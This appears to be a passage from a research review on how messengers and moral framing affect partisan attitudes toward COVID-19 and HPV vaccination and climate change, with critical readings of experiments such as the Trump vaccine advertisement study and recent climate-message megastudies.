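| Analysis | Extra vaccinations per treated county | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Planned model, one month before to one month after | 10 | −264 to 283 |
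| With population correction, same dates | 103 | −52 to 257 |
| Planned model, two weeks before to five days after | −1 | −135 to 132 |
| With population correction, same dates | 43 | −35 to 122 |

The correction is sensible because the control counties happened to have about 3,200 more residents on average than the treated ones, and larger counties were adding vaccinations faster. With or without the advertisement, counties added about 275 more vaccinations for every 10,000 extra residents. If the campaign had done nothing, the control counties should therefore have gained nearly 90 more vaccinations each than the treated counties. Without a correction, this difference would hide most of an effect of 103 vaccinations per county.

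Few people would object to this correction if the researchers had planned it, but they chose it after seeing the data, when they could also have chosen other corrections, dates or measures. In *Their signal-to-noise ratio was low* (Gelman, 2024), Adam Zelizer complains that this "smells like the garden of forking paths." He means that researchers with many reasonable ways to analyze their data can, without being dishonest, end up with one that happens to produce a result.

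Gelman objects more to the statistical test. Larsen and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which counts only increases as evidence that the advertisement had an effect. If the advertisement had no effect, chance would produce an increase this large about 10% of the time. The usual two-tailed test also counts decreases, which raises the figure to 19%. By convention, researchers want it below 5%.

Larsen and colleagues defend the one-tailed test by arguing that nobody would turn down a vaccine because of this advertisement. That may be too confident, since surveys have found that Trump's endorsement put many Democrats off. But nearly all Democrats were already vaccinated by October 2021, so the advertisement could have deterred few of them.

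Gelman doesn't think the effect was zero. He thinks the researchers should have reported how uncertain they were, and that policymakers could still reasonably choose to run the campaign. This seems right, given how little the advertisement cost. Even if it added only 10 vaccinations per county, each would have cost about $10, still less than in the Swedish experiment. But it would be a mistake to budget on the assumption that each dollar will produce one vaccination.

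The experiment also can't establish how long the effect lasted. The estimated difference between treated and control counties peaked at about 100 vaccinations roughly two weeks after the campaign ended, then shrank. Because vaccinations can't be undone, a real decline would mean that the advertisement mainly led people to get vaccinated sooner than they otherwise would have. But by then the estimates were too noisy to show whether the decline was real.

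### Why a party's own leader might persuade

An endorsement could work by giving people information. Trump's supporters might conclude that the vaccine is safer than they had thought if they believe he knows about it, or if they notice that he is recommending something unpopular with his own voters. An endorsement could also work by showing people what their group accepts, so that getting vaccinated no longer feels like siding with the Democrats. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) calls these the "inference" and "identity" models of party cues.

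If endorsements persuade people by conveying information, a campaign might be able to use any speaker its audience trusts on the subject, but if they persuade by signaling group acceptance, the campaign needs someone who can speak for the group.

In a survey that Larsen and colleagues ran in August and September 2021, 40% of unvaccinated Republicans said they had a great deal of confidence in what Trump said about taking the vaccine, compared with 23% for their own doctor and 11% for the scientific community. Some of them may have been expressing loyalty to Trump, but there is similar evidence from calmer times. Krupenkin (2020), in *Does Partisanship Affect Compliance with Government Recommendations?*, found that under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, supporters of the president's party were 4 to 10 points more likely to vaccinate than supporters of the other party. She attributed this to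 greater trust in government.

Other evidence favors group acceptance. Pink and colleagues found that the Republican endorsement changed how much participants thought Republican politicians wanted them to get vaccinated, and that this belief statistically accounted for the effect. James Druckman, one of the researchers, said in Northwestern University's *Want to vaccinate more Americans?* (2021) that respondents followed the cue "because they would do what they were told."

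*A test of vaccine endorsement by political in- versus out-group sources* (Wallace and Wegener, 2023) compared endorsements by Trump and Obama in March 2021. Trump's endorsement made Republicans more likely to say they would get vaccinated and Democrats less likely. The effect could be explained by how much people liked the speaker and how biased they thought he was, but not by how expert or trustworthy they thought he was. If Republicans had been treating Trump as a source of medical information, his perceived expertise should have mattered.

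None of this is conclusive, because the researchers randomly assigned endorsements but not the beliefs and feelings that might explain their effects. Deciding to get vaccinated may make someone like the speaker more. People also don't always know why they changed their minds.

In the county experiment, the advertisement appeared to work better in counties where Trump's share of the vote was below 69.4%, the experiment's median, and to have no effect in the counties that supported him most. If loyalty to Trump alone explained the advertisement's effect, it should have worked best in those counties. Larsen and colleagues suggest that people in the most conservative places faced more pressure from those around them not to vaccinate. That would fit the group account if people learn what their group accepts from their neighbors as well as from its leader.

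But the experiment had no second advertisement for comparison. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that they may just have made a good advertisement, and that one without politicians might have worked as well.

Reddinger, Levine and Charness (2022), in *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?*, did compare speakers, showing 963 unvaccinated conservatives an endorsement from one of several famous people in April 2021. Trump's endorsement did better than that of Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, but no better than those of the football player Tom Brady or Barack and Michelle Obama. Neither account predicts that conservatives would respond equally to Trump and the Obamas. Because every participant saw an endorsement, those from Trump, Brady and the Obamas may all have had no effect.

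### Too early for Democrats, too late for Republicans

Baxter-King and colleagues have since published the largest test of vaccine endorsements, and its results are much less encouraging. In October 2020, before any vaccine was available, they described a hypothetical one to 14,946 adults and told some of them that Trump had endorsed it. His endorsement made strong Republicans more willing to take the vaccine and Democrats less willing. Overall, the share of people who said they were likely to take it fell by 9 points. An endorsement from Fauci raised that share by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties.

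The researchers tried again in spring 2021 with 7,249 people who were still unvaccinated. None of the eight endorsements they tested, including Trump's, clearly raised people's intentions to get vaccinated. Joe Biden's lowered them by 10 points and Obama's by 11, and unvaccinated Democrats seemed to react much as Republicans did. This surprised the researchers, who speculate that these Democrats had weak ties to their party, or that any endorsement made people suspicious of the vaccine.

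These results are hard to reconcile with those of Pink and colleagues. The form of the endorsement may partly explain the difference. Baxter-King and colleagues presented the endorsement as one line in a list of the vaccine's properties, while Robertson and colleagues, who also reported a positive effect, showed people a video of Trump speaking. Reddinger and colleagues instead attribute their own weak results to timing. By April 2021, about half of American adults had received a dose, and the rest were on average harder to persuade.

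A divisive leader's appeal to their own side is hard to time. In October 2020, Republicans were still open to Trump's endorsement, but it put off so many Democrats that it did more harm than good. A year later, few unvaccinated Democrats were left to put off, but the Republicans who were still unvaccinated had heard months of argument and had mostly made up their minds. Showing the endorsement only to Republicans might have avoided the problem in 2020, though a president's statements are difficult to keep from Democrats.

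Baxter-King and colleagues recommend information and official guidance, which tend to move both parties in the same direction. In fall 2022, they told vaccinated people who had not had a booster about a likely winter surge and the benefits of boosters. Intentions to get one rose by 8 points, about equally across the parties, so support grew but the party gap did not narrow. However, these people had already accepted the vaccine once. When the researchers gave unvaccinated people facts about the more contagious Delta variant in September 2021, they detected no effect, so information was no solution for the most reluctant either.

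### A small effect and a reluctant messenger

Even if Larsen and colleagues' central estimate is correct, the advertisement did little to narrow the party gap. An extra 103 vaccinations is about 0.2% of the population of an average treated county. When the researchers analyzed vaccination rates instead of counts, they estimated an increase of 0.57 percentage points, compared with a party gap of 29 points. Americans were receiving around a million doses a day that month, according to Stars and Stripes' *Ads featuring Trump endorsing COVID vaccine helped boost rates* (2022), so the whole campaign added about as many vaccinations as were given across the country in two and a half hours.

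A bigger campaign might have achieved more, since the average treated county received only 19 showings for every 100 residents. But it would still have faced a lasting partisan divide. *Partisan differences in healthcare decision-making* reports that party remains a stronger predictor of COVID-19 vaccination than education, race or health insurance.

Trump had also tweeted against vaccines in the past. *Antecedents of Vaccine Hesitancy in WEIRD and East Asian Contexts* describes an experiment after the 2016 election in which his supporters became more hesitant about vaccines after reading those tweets. A 27-second advertisement had to compete with Trump's earlier tweets and with messages from Republican leaders, who, according to Larsen and colleagues, often played down the danger of COVID-19 and repeated false claims about the vaccine.

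The researchers didn't need Trump's help because they could reuse interviews he had already given, though those were seven months old when the campaign began. When Trump praised the vaccines to his strongest supporters later in 2021, some of the crowds booed, which gives a politician a good reason to avoid the topic. Speakers who don't depend on those voters may be easier to recruit. Larsen and colleagues cite another experiment in which a message from a military general increased support for masks among conservatives.

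## Like-minded advocates on HPV vaccination and climate change

A pastor or a retired general can share an audience's values just as a party leader can, but has no voters to lose by taking an unpopular position. Researchers have tested messages from speakers like these about climate change and about vaccination against the human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer.

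In 2006 the Centers for Disease Control recommended the new HPV vaccine for girls aged 11 or 12, and campaigners asked states to require it for school. Women's groups supported the requirement and traditional religious groups opposed it. Many states rejected the requirement, and by 2009 only Virginia and the District of Columbia had adopted it. The vaccine against hepatitis B, another sexually transmitted virus, had not caused a similar dispute. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how values shape beliefs about risk, notes that more than 90% of children were getting the hepatitis B vaccine during the same years.

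### Four invented experts

*Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) tested whether the conflict arises partly because people trust claims about danger more when the speaker seems to share their values. Its 2007 experiment included 1,538 American adults, who had already said how much they agreed with 30 statements about how society should work.

The answers placed each person on two scales. One ran from egalitarian to hierarchical, and people at the hierarchical end agreed, for example, that the decline of the traditional family causes many social problems. The other ran from communitarian to individualist, and people at the individualist end wanted society to leave adults responsible for their own lives. The researchers expected hierarchical individualists to fear the vaccine most, because requiring it seemed to condone sex outside traditional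 norms and took a decision away from individuals. They expected egalitarian communitarians to fear it least. The scales measure values rather than party affiliation, so the results apply to the party gap only indirectly.

One group of 254 people gave their opinions of the vaccine straight away. Another 252 first read two opposing arguments. The supporter wrote that the vaccine blocks the types of HPV behind 70% of cervical cancers and that regulators had certified it safe. The opponent replied that cervical cancer is rare, that vaccinated girls would feel falsely secure and take more sexual risks, and that dangerous side effects might still emerge.

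The remaining 1,032 people read the same two arguments, each with a photograph of its supposed author and a list of his books. The researchers invented four authors, all white men, one for each combination of values. The hierarchical individualist's books included *The War on American Manhood*, and the egalitarian communitarian's included *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia*. The researchers randomly assigned which two of the four men each participant saw and which side each man took.

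Participants then answered seven questions about the vaccine's risks and benefits, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 (safe and useful) to 4 (dangerous). The table shows the estimated scores for a typical member of each of the two most opposed groups.

| What people saw | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
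| Arguments without authors | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Authors on the expected sides | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Authors equally close to the reader's values | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |
| Authors on the unexpected sides | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |

Balanced arguments alone more than tripled the disagreement. It grew further when the hierarchical individualist argued against the vaccine and the egalitarian communitarian argued for it, roughly as Americans were seeing in the news. When the two men swapped sides, the disagreement fell to 0.16, too small to distinguish from zero. The other two groups, hierarchical communitarians and egalitarian individualists, followed the same pattern.

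### What the swap did and didn't change

In the swap, people met someone like themselves arguing the side they were inclined to reject and someone unlike themselves arguing the side they were inclined to accept. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes, because the researchers combined them in a single score. They placed every participant and advocate on a map whose axes were the two value scales. A participant's score was their distance from the vaccine's supporter minus their distance from its opponent. Someone 1.5 units from the supporter and 0.5 from the opponent would score 1, and each additional unit was associated with a risk rating 0.19 points higher.

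This formula applies the same 0.19 to everyone, so the table shows both groups moving by about the same amount when the authors were swapped. The skeptics' score fell by 0.34 and the enthusiasts' rose by 0.33, which left the average fear of the vaccine the same. The skeptics may really have moved more than the enthusiasts, or less. The swap narrowed the difference between the groups by 0.67 points, but the size of that change is quite uncertain, with a 95% range of about 0.2 to 1.1.

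Even in the best case, the swap only returned the gap between the two groups to its original size, and both groups were more afraid of the vaccine than people who had read no arguments. That comparison is a little less secure because the groups without authors took part in April and the others in August. A health official who wanted girls vaccinated would want the conservative expert to speak in favor, but would have no reason to recruit a progressive expert to speak against.

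Kahan and colleagues themselves advise against arranging such debates. Nobody controls who says what in public, and people who suspect a speaker was planted may take it as a sign that the speaker's case is weak. The researchers cite Rick Perry, the conservative Republican governor of Texas, who ordered HPV vaccination for schoolgirls in 2007. He looked like the ideal unexpected advocate until it emerged that the vaccine's manufacturer, Merck, had contributed to his re-election campaign. The legislature overturned his order.

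They prefer a debate in which people of varied values sincerely argue on both sides. The most similar condition in their experiment, in which the authors were equally close to the reader's values, reduced the difference from 0.83 to 0.50. The swap reduced it more, but organizers can pursue a varied debate openly.

### Conservative speakers in two competitive districts

Matthew Goldberg and three colleagues tried the one-sided version on climate change in a 2021 study in *Nature Climate Change*. From July 19 to August 20, 2019, they showed online videos to residents of two competitive congressional districts, one near St. Louis and one near Atlanta. According to The Journalist's Resource, they randomly chose which ZIP codes would get the videos, and residents there received an average of about seven.

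The four speakers were Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist and evangelical Christian; Ron Keys, a retired Air Force general; Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman; and Jerry Taylor, the Republican president of a centrist think tank. According to the Partnership for Responsible Growth's *Conservatives Speak on Climate*, Hayhoe talked about her faith, while Inglis and Taylor explained why they had stopped doubting climate change. Keys said rising seas were affecting at least 19 military bases.

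The researchers surveyed 1,600 people before the campaign and a different 1,600 afterward, half of them in the ZIP codes that got the videos. The second survey included 540 Republicans and 418 Democrats. Among Republicans, 40% in the treated group said global warming is real, compared with 33% in the control group. The shares who said humans cause it were 29% and 19%, and the shares who said it will harm future generations were 41% and 25%.

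Democrats moved too, although the campaign wasn't aimed at them. Among Democrats, 93% of the treated group said global warming is real, compared with 87% of the control group, and 85% said humans cause it, compared with 76%. The party gap therefore shrank by only about one point on each question, from 54 points to 53 and from 57 to 56. It probably narrowed more on harm to future generations, where Republicans moved most and Democrats showed no comparable increase.

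If half of the 540 Republicans were in the treated group, the margin of error on each Republican difference is 7 or 8 points. The 16-point difference is then very unlikely to be due to chance, and the 10-point difference is fairly unlikely to be, but the 7-point difference could be. The true margins are probably wider, because people in the same ZIP code tend to resemble each other.

Surveys before and after a campaign are weak evidence on their own, since a heat wave or a televised debate in the same month could also change people's minds. The control ZIP codes mostly solve that problem here, because national news would have reached both groups. But the researchers surveyed different people each time, so they couldn't track whether any individual's views changed. Someone who had just watched seven climate videos may also have been more willing to answer a survey about climate. The researchers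 didn't measure how long the effects lasted.

The location may also have helped. Goldberg expected people in politically mixed areas to be easier to persuade because they are used to hearing other views. Grist also reports that the campaign targeted moderate Republicans. The same videos might be less persuasive in a heavily Republican district, where a common response to climate change needs support just as much.

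### Separating the speaker from the message

Nobody in the two districts saw a liberal present the same facts, so we can't tell from the campaign whether conservative speakers made the difference. A Republican who cares about the armed forces might worry about flooded bases no matter who mentions them.

Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, varied who delivered a correction while keeping its message constant. All 1,338 participants, recruited online, read an article in which the Republican senator James Inhofe denied that humans are warming the planet. The article ended there for some participants, while the rest also read a correction from scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians. The corrections used nearly identical words, including a closing quotation that the researchers attributed to a NASA climatologist, a Democratic senator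 or a Republican congressman.

Republicans and independents were most likely to accept the correction when it came from Republicans. The advantage was largest on how serious climate change is, where the Republican politicians did up to 15% better than the scientists (*Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they*, The Monkey Cage, 2018). Democrats also agreed more with climate science after a Republican's correction than after a Democrat's. This suggests that a Republican speaker can win over one party without losing the other, unlike Trump when he endorsed a COVID-19 vaccine in 2020.

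The researchers' pilot study, with about 970 people, had less clear results. Participants rated their agreement that human activity drives climate change from 1 to 10. Republicans averaged 5.4 after reading only a denial and 6.2 after a Republican correction, while Democrats averaged 8.4 and 8.0. About a third of the narrowing between the parties therefore came from lower agreement among Democrats. But that decline is barely distinguishable from chance, and the corrections in the pilot differed in wording.

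Only about a fifth of the participants in the main experiment called themselves Republicans, so the central result comes from a few hundred people divided among four versions of the article. *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (2021) reports more discouraging results from a later experiment on misperceptions about the threats from COVID-19 and climate change and the effectiveness of vaccines. Partisan messages had limited effects, and corrections that cited a scientific consensus never did better than ordinary ones.

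### Getting attention outside a survey

Benegal and Scruggs excluded participants who couldn't say afterward what Inhofe's position was. This is sensible in an experiment about persuasion, but a campaign's audience includes people who ignore it.

*Not Getting the Message on Climate* (Carnes and Henderson, 2025) tested climate messages on people who were free to ignore them. An established nonprofit that promotes conservative solutions to climate change mailed postcards on a large scale, using messages based on earlier survey experiments. The postcards changed none of the key attitudes. In a survey, the same postcards persuaded people only if the survey made them pay attention.

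Thad Kousser and colleagues found a similar drop in a campaign meant to increase trust in elections among conservative voters in Texas during the 2024 election. The campaign raised neither turnout nor general confidence in elections, although similar messages had produced large effects in surveys, according to Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*.

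Goldberg's results look unusually large compared with these. The Climate Advocacy Lab, summarizing reviews of climate persuasion, puts the average effect at one changed mind for every 43 people who see a message, or a little over 2 percentage points. The Republican shifts in the two districts were three to seven times as large. Seven videos may be harder to ignore than a postcard, but with so few Republicans in each group, luck could also have inflated the estimates. A campaign planner would be safer expecting an effect nearer the average. The same summary suggests that conservative leaders are among the better messengers for conservatives, so the choice of speaker may still matter even if the effect is small.

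### When a group disowns its messenger

Participants in the HPV experiment knew little about the advocates beyond their faces, books and university posts, and heard nobody denounce them. Outside the experiment, a dissenter's allies can argue back, and the audience may decide that the dissenter never really belonged to their group.

Pope Francis had this problem with conservative American Catholics. In June 2015 he published an encyclical, a formal letter to the Church, that called action on climate change a moral duty. Catholics were already split by party, with 62% of Catholic Democrats and 24% of Catholic Republicans believing that humans were changing the climate. Nan Li and colleagues analyzed 1,381 telephone interviews from the week before the encyclical and 1,374 from two weeks after. They found no general rise in concern among people who knew about the encyclical, according to the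 Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's Encyclical Did Not Raise Broad Public Concern Over Climate Change*.

*Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics* reports that liberals who had heard of the Pope's letter on climate change were more worried about the issue than other liberals, while conservatives who had heard of it were less worried than other conservatives. Conservative Catholics, caught between their Church and their political allies, gave the Pope less credibility on climate change. Sharing his religion did not persuade them when his message conflicted with their politics, so clergy may also struggle to win over conservatives on AI.

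The letter may not have caused all of this, because Li and colleagues couldn't randomly choose who heard about it, and people who follow the news closely tend to hold more partisan views. In a follow-up, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2017) reported that knowing about the letter had no direct effect on how serious people thought climate change was. It did make the Pope more credible on climate, mainly among liberals. So the evidence that he failed to win over conservatives is stronger than the evidence that he drove them further away.

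For politicians, losing standing can mean losing office. Benegal and Scruggs point to Inglis, who lost his 2010 Republican primary after calling for action on climate change. In *Republican Voters Want Climate Leadership*, the Climate Leadership Council, an advocacy group, attributes the defeats of five members of Congress to redistricting, ethics violations or votes on other issues, not to climate. The council wants Republicans to speak up, so it has a motive to play down the danger. But defeats usually have several causes, and a single case like Inglis's doesn't establish a pattern. Even if the danger is small, politicians who believe it is real will be harder to recruit.

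Inglis was still useful after his defeat, since nine years later he was one of the four speakers in Goldberg's videos. Benegal and Scruggs suggest that dissent like his persuades people partly because it is rare and risky for the speaker. If they are right, making it safer for Republicans to speak about climate change would lead more of them to do so, but each might be a little less convincing.

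## Climate arguments framed in conservative values

The four conservatives in Goldberg's videos also made arguments that tend to appeal to conservatives. Keys talked about military bases and Hayhoe about her faith. If these arguments were partly why the videos persuaded viewers, a campaign could use them without a conservative speaker. That is the hope behind value-congruent framing, which keeps the same position (climate change is a serious problem) but changes the reason for holding it.

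### The theory

Most research on the subject starts from moral foundations theory, a psychological theory of what people care about when they judge right and wrong. It originally listed five concerns: care for others, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity, which covers sacredness and disgust when someone spoils something clean or holy. Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek found in 2009 that liberals endorse care and fairness more than conservatives do, while conservatives endorse loyalty, authority and purity more. Psychologists call those three the binding foundations because they hold groups together.

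Feinberg and Willer (2013) argued in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes* that environmental appeals are mostly about harm and care, so liberals see a moral issue and conservatives don't. If so, the divide comes partly from how environmentalists make their case, and an appeal to purity should move conservatives more than the usual appeal does.

Feinberg and Willer tested each step. In one study, 187 people read about a man's ordinary day and rated how moral he was from 1 to 6. Some read that he recycled his water bottle after lunch, and others read that he threw it in the garbage. More liberal participants rated him 4.5 when he recycled the bottle and 3.6 when he threw it away. Among more conservative participants, what he did with the bottle made no clear difference to the rating.

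Coders rated 51 environmental videos and 232 newspaper opinion pieces for how much each drew on the five concerns, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (extremely).

| Concern | Videos | Opinion pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Fairness | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Loyalty | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Authority | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Purity | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Care came first in both, as the theory predicts, though the videos appealed to loyalty slightly more than to fairness.

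The evidence that liberals moralize the environment more is weaker. When 476 students explained why acting in an environmentally friendly way did or didn't matter to them, liberals gave more moral reasons, but the correlation was only 0.14, so ideology accounted for about 2% of the variation in how moral the reasons were.

The logic is also incomplete, because conservatives may care about purity more than liberals do without caring about it more than harm. Suppose a typical conservative rates both concerns at 4 out of 5, while a typical liberal rates harm at 5 and purity at 2. An appeal to purity would persuade the conservative no better than an appeal to harm, and it would leave the two closer together only because it persuaded the liberal less.

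### Purity, patriotism and technology

For their main experiment, Feinberg and Willer recruited 308 people through Craigslist and randomly gave each one of three articles. The harm article described the destruction people cause and urged readers to care for nature, with pictures of tree stumps, a barren coral reef and land cracked by drought. The purity article described how contaminated the environment had become and urged readers to clean and purify it, with pictures of a cloud of pollution over a city, a person drinking dirty water and a forest covered in garbage. The third article was a history of neckties.

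Conservatives who read the purity article expressed more concern for the environment than those who read either of the other articles. Liberals answered much the same whichever article they read. Among people who read the purity article, liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly in their environmental attitudes, and the gap in their belief in global warming shrank but did not disappear. Conservatives who read the purity article clearly supported environmental laws more than those who read the harm article, but the increase relative to those who read the article about neckties could have been due to chance.

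The purity article also disgusted conservatives more than the harm article did, and this statistically accounted for part of its effect. That fits the theory, but the articles differed in subject as well as in values. Someone might worry about dirty drinking water but not a distant coral reef for reasons unrelated to sacredness. Feinberg and Willer also suggest that readers may have taken the purity article's author for a fellow conservative, in which case the article worked much as a message from their own side would.

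The "conservatives" in these results were barely right of center. Feinberg and Willer estimated the answers of someone one standard deviation to the right of their sample's average, which was about 4.4 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative). The experiment is therefore weak evidence about committed conservatives, the people a campaign would most want to reach.

Christopher Wolsko, Hector Ariceaga and Jesse Seiden added patriotism to environmental appeals in 2016. Some participants read an appeal to reduce harm to the environment. Others read that they should take pride in the American tradition of civic duty and take responsibility for the land they call home. The second appeal, illustrated with flags and bald eagles, presented protecting nature as a matter of patriotism, obedience to authority and purity. According to OSU-Cascades' *Framing discourse around conservative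 values shifts climate change attitudes* (2016), conservatives moved toward environmental positions and liberals showed no noticeable change.

Dan Kahan, who led the experiment on HPV vaccination, and four colleagues changed the proposed solution rather than the moral argument. In *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, 2015), they reasoned that people who prize commerce and industry resist climate science because they expect it to lead to restrictions on both. Geoengineering instead applies human ingenuity to the same danger by deliberately altering the planet to offset warming, for example by spraying clouds to make them reflect more sunlight.

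About 1,500 Americans and 1,500 English people took part. Each first read one of three news stories, which are described in an earlier draft, *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*. In the "anti-pollution" story, which had a picture of smokestacks, scientists demanded stricter limits on carbon dioxide. In the geoengineering story, which had drawings of carbon scrubbers and a cloud-spraying vessel, scientists called for more investment in the technology. The control story was about a town's rules on paying for traffic lights. Everyone then read the same scientific article and rated how sound it was. The article warned that carbon dioxide would stay in the atmosphere longer than researchers had thought.

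Hierarchical individualists disagreed less with egalitarian communitarians about the article after reading about geoengineering than after reading about emission limits, but about as much as after reading about traffic lights. The call for limits increased polarization, mainly in the United States. The geoengineering story avoided that increase but did not reduce the polarization that already existed.

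On a standardized scale, hierarchical individualists rated the article 0.17 points sounder after the geoengineering story than after the anti-pollution story, while egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 points less sound. More than half of the narrowing therefore came from people on the left losing confidence in the science. The two sides' disagreement about how dangerous climate change is did not differ significantly between the three groups. The geoengineering group as a whole was slightly more worried about the climate than the control group, which offers some reassurance to anyone who fears that talk of a technical fix makes people complacent.

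Kahan and colleagues defend the comparison with the anti-pollution story by noting that real life has no control condition. People hear about climate science alongside proposals to address climate change, usually by cutting emissions. This is a good argument for discussing more solutions, but it supports a weaker claim than the one people usually draw from the study, that mentioning geoengineering reduces polarization over climate change.

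### Attempts to repeat the results

Other researchers have had mixed results with these frames. A 2021 experiment in Turkey reproduced the purity article's effect on environmental attitudes. In the United States, Jarret Crawford failed to reproduce a key Wolsko result in a 2018 study that was preregistered but never published.

Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023), in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives’ Pro-Environmentalism?*, report Crawford's failure along with their own. They wrote separate messages for loyalty, authority and purity, and checked that most readers could tell which value each one expressed. They showed 705 Americans one of these messages or a plain one that said protecting nature was important and listed the same everyday steps, such as recycling and driving less. None of the three frames narrowed the divide between liberals and conservatives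 in what people intended to do or whether they wanted more information.

The messages were only a few sentences each, a weaker treatment than Feinberg and Willer's illustrated article, and just 30% of the participants were conservatives, or about 50 per group. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their frames may have been too weak. *Green and Good?*, an experiment with 715 American adults, tested five moral frames and also found no benefit from matching a climate message to a person's values, though a mismatch did make the message seem less effective.

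By this point, readers could find experiments to support whichever view they preferred. Nearly all the experiments had a few hundred participants, and each team wrote its own messages and chose its own outcome measures.

### The registered report

A much larger test of climate messages came from Jan Voelkel, who also led the Strengthening Democracy megastudy. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) first ran five replication studies of three highly cited strategies, with 3,216 people in total, and found limited evidence that any of the strategies persuaded people. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies in one study of 13,544 Americans. Choosing messages by citations kept the team from favoring its own ideas and meant that it tested the advice climate campaigners were most likely to have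 heard.

In a registered report, researchers send a journal their plan before collecting data, including the outcomes they will measure and how they will analyze them. Reviewers criticize the plan while it can still change. If the journal accepts it, the editors commit to publishing the results however they turn out. *Nature Climate Change* accepted the plan for this study in August 2023 and published the results in early 2026.

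Registering an analysis in advance prevents researchers from choosing the one that gives the best result and claiming they had always intended it. The study of the Trump vaccine advertisement also had a plan, but its headline estimate depended on a correction that wasn't in it. Reviewers of a registered report might have asked for that correction before anyone knew how it would change the estimate.

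The journal's commitment also keeps disappointing results from going unpublished, which a public plan alone does not. Crawford had registered his replication of Wolsko's work, but it never appeared in a journal, so anyone who read only the journals would have seen Wolsko's successful result but not the failed replication. A registered report can still suffer from bad luck or badly written messages. Involving people who believe in the messages helps reduce the second risk, and Feinberg, Willer and Wolsko are all co-authors of the 2026 paper, as is Crawford.

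Six of the ten messages significantly changed several of the attitudes the team had said it would measure. The effects ranged from 1 to 4 percentage points. None of the ten increased donations to environmental causes.

These small effects may explain the weak results of the five replications, which averaged about 640 people each. Even if each study had only two groups, and answers on a 100-point scale had a typical standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error would be about 4 points. Experiments of that size would usually miss effects of 1 to 4 points. The founding experiments would usually miss them too, so when a small study reports a large effect, chance has probably inflated it.

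According to ScienceUpFirst's summary of the study, the most successful message told people that climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, and warned them about fake debates meant to hide that agreement. Psychologists call such a warning inoculation. Neither part of the message appealed specifically to conservative values.

An appeal to protect the purity of American land also had a large effect by the study's standards, so the purity frame worked in a much tougher test than the one that made it well known. But Voelkel and colleagues found that persuasiveness varied little across party lines, which contradicts the theory that a purity message works because conservatives care more about purity than liberals do.

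The team couldn't establish why the most effective messages worked, because those messages changed several of the beliefs and feelings that might explain persuasion. For example, an appeal to the purity of American land could work through disgust, national pride or a reminder of a favorite park, but only disgust is part of the purity theory.

The finding on party differences is more certain for the ten messages together than for any one of them. If the groups were equal in size and evenly split by party, each message reached roughly 600 Democrats and 600 Republicans. With a standard deviation of 25 points in the answers, the margin of error on the difference in a message's effect between the parties would again be about 4 points, as large as the biggest effect in the study. One of the ten messages could therefore have worked a point or two better among Republicans without the study detecting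 it. The study would very likely have detected a difference big enough to erase the partisan divide, as Feinberg and Willer's article appeared to do in 2013.

### Persuading everyone equally

A message that moves both parties equally can persuade a good many conservatives and leave the party gap exactly where it was.

Even if the theory is right about whom these frames persuade, effects of the size in the registered report would leave most of the partisan gap in place. In the control areas of Goldberg's campaign, the parties were 54 points apart on whether global warming is real. A message that added 4 points among Republicans and none among Democrats would narrow that gap to 50.

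Equal effects help a campaign that wants more support for a climate law. It can send everyone the same message, which is cheaper than working out who holds which values, and nobody can accuse it of telling each side a different story. Wolsko recommended something close to this in 2016, when he told OSU-Cascades that "the classic move is to segment people along these ideological lines" and suggested a more inclusive way of talking about the environment instead.

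The result is disappointing for anyone whose main aim is to stop a risk from dividing the parties. Value-congruent framing was supposed to narrow the partisan gap by persuading people whom ordinary appeals don't move. If a purity appeal persuades Democrats as much as Republicans, it is a decent message but not especially useful for reducing polarization.

### The case for tailored frames

Defenders of these frames can cite another megastudy from the same winter. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 treatments on 31,324 Americans and measured their willingness to act, from attending a march to giving money. Feinberg and Willer, with Kylie Fuller, supplied a new version of the purity frame.

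This treatment was far more elaborate than the 2013 article. In their supplementary material, Goldwert and Vlasceanu describe a text about America's "sacred wonders" and how they could be lost, with three examples: dirty air over the Great Smoky Mountains, the Old Faithful geyser drying up, and giant trees burning in Sequoia National Park. Participants rated how disgusted they felt and how sinful it would be to lose such places, and wrote about how Americans were failing to keep them pure. The treatments in the study were designed to take four or five minutes.

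The purity frame raised financial advocacy by 6 points on a measure that combined donations with a commitment to move money out of banks that fund fossil fuels. It raised donations the most of the 17 treatments, by about 7% of the maximum gift. Among Republicans, it raised financial advocacy by 7 points, more than any other treatment, while most of the others had little effect.

The increase in donations is hard to reconcile with the registered report, where no message increased giving. The longer treatment may explain the difference, since writing about spoiled national parks takes more involvement than reading a short message. Participants in Goldwert and colleagues' study also gave away money the researchers had provided, which is easier than giving one's own. Chance is a less likely explanation, because the 95% range for the increase was 4% to 10% of the maximum.

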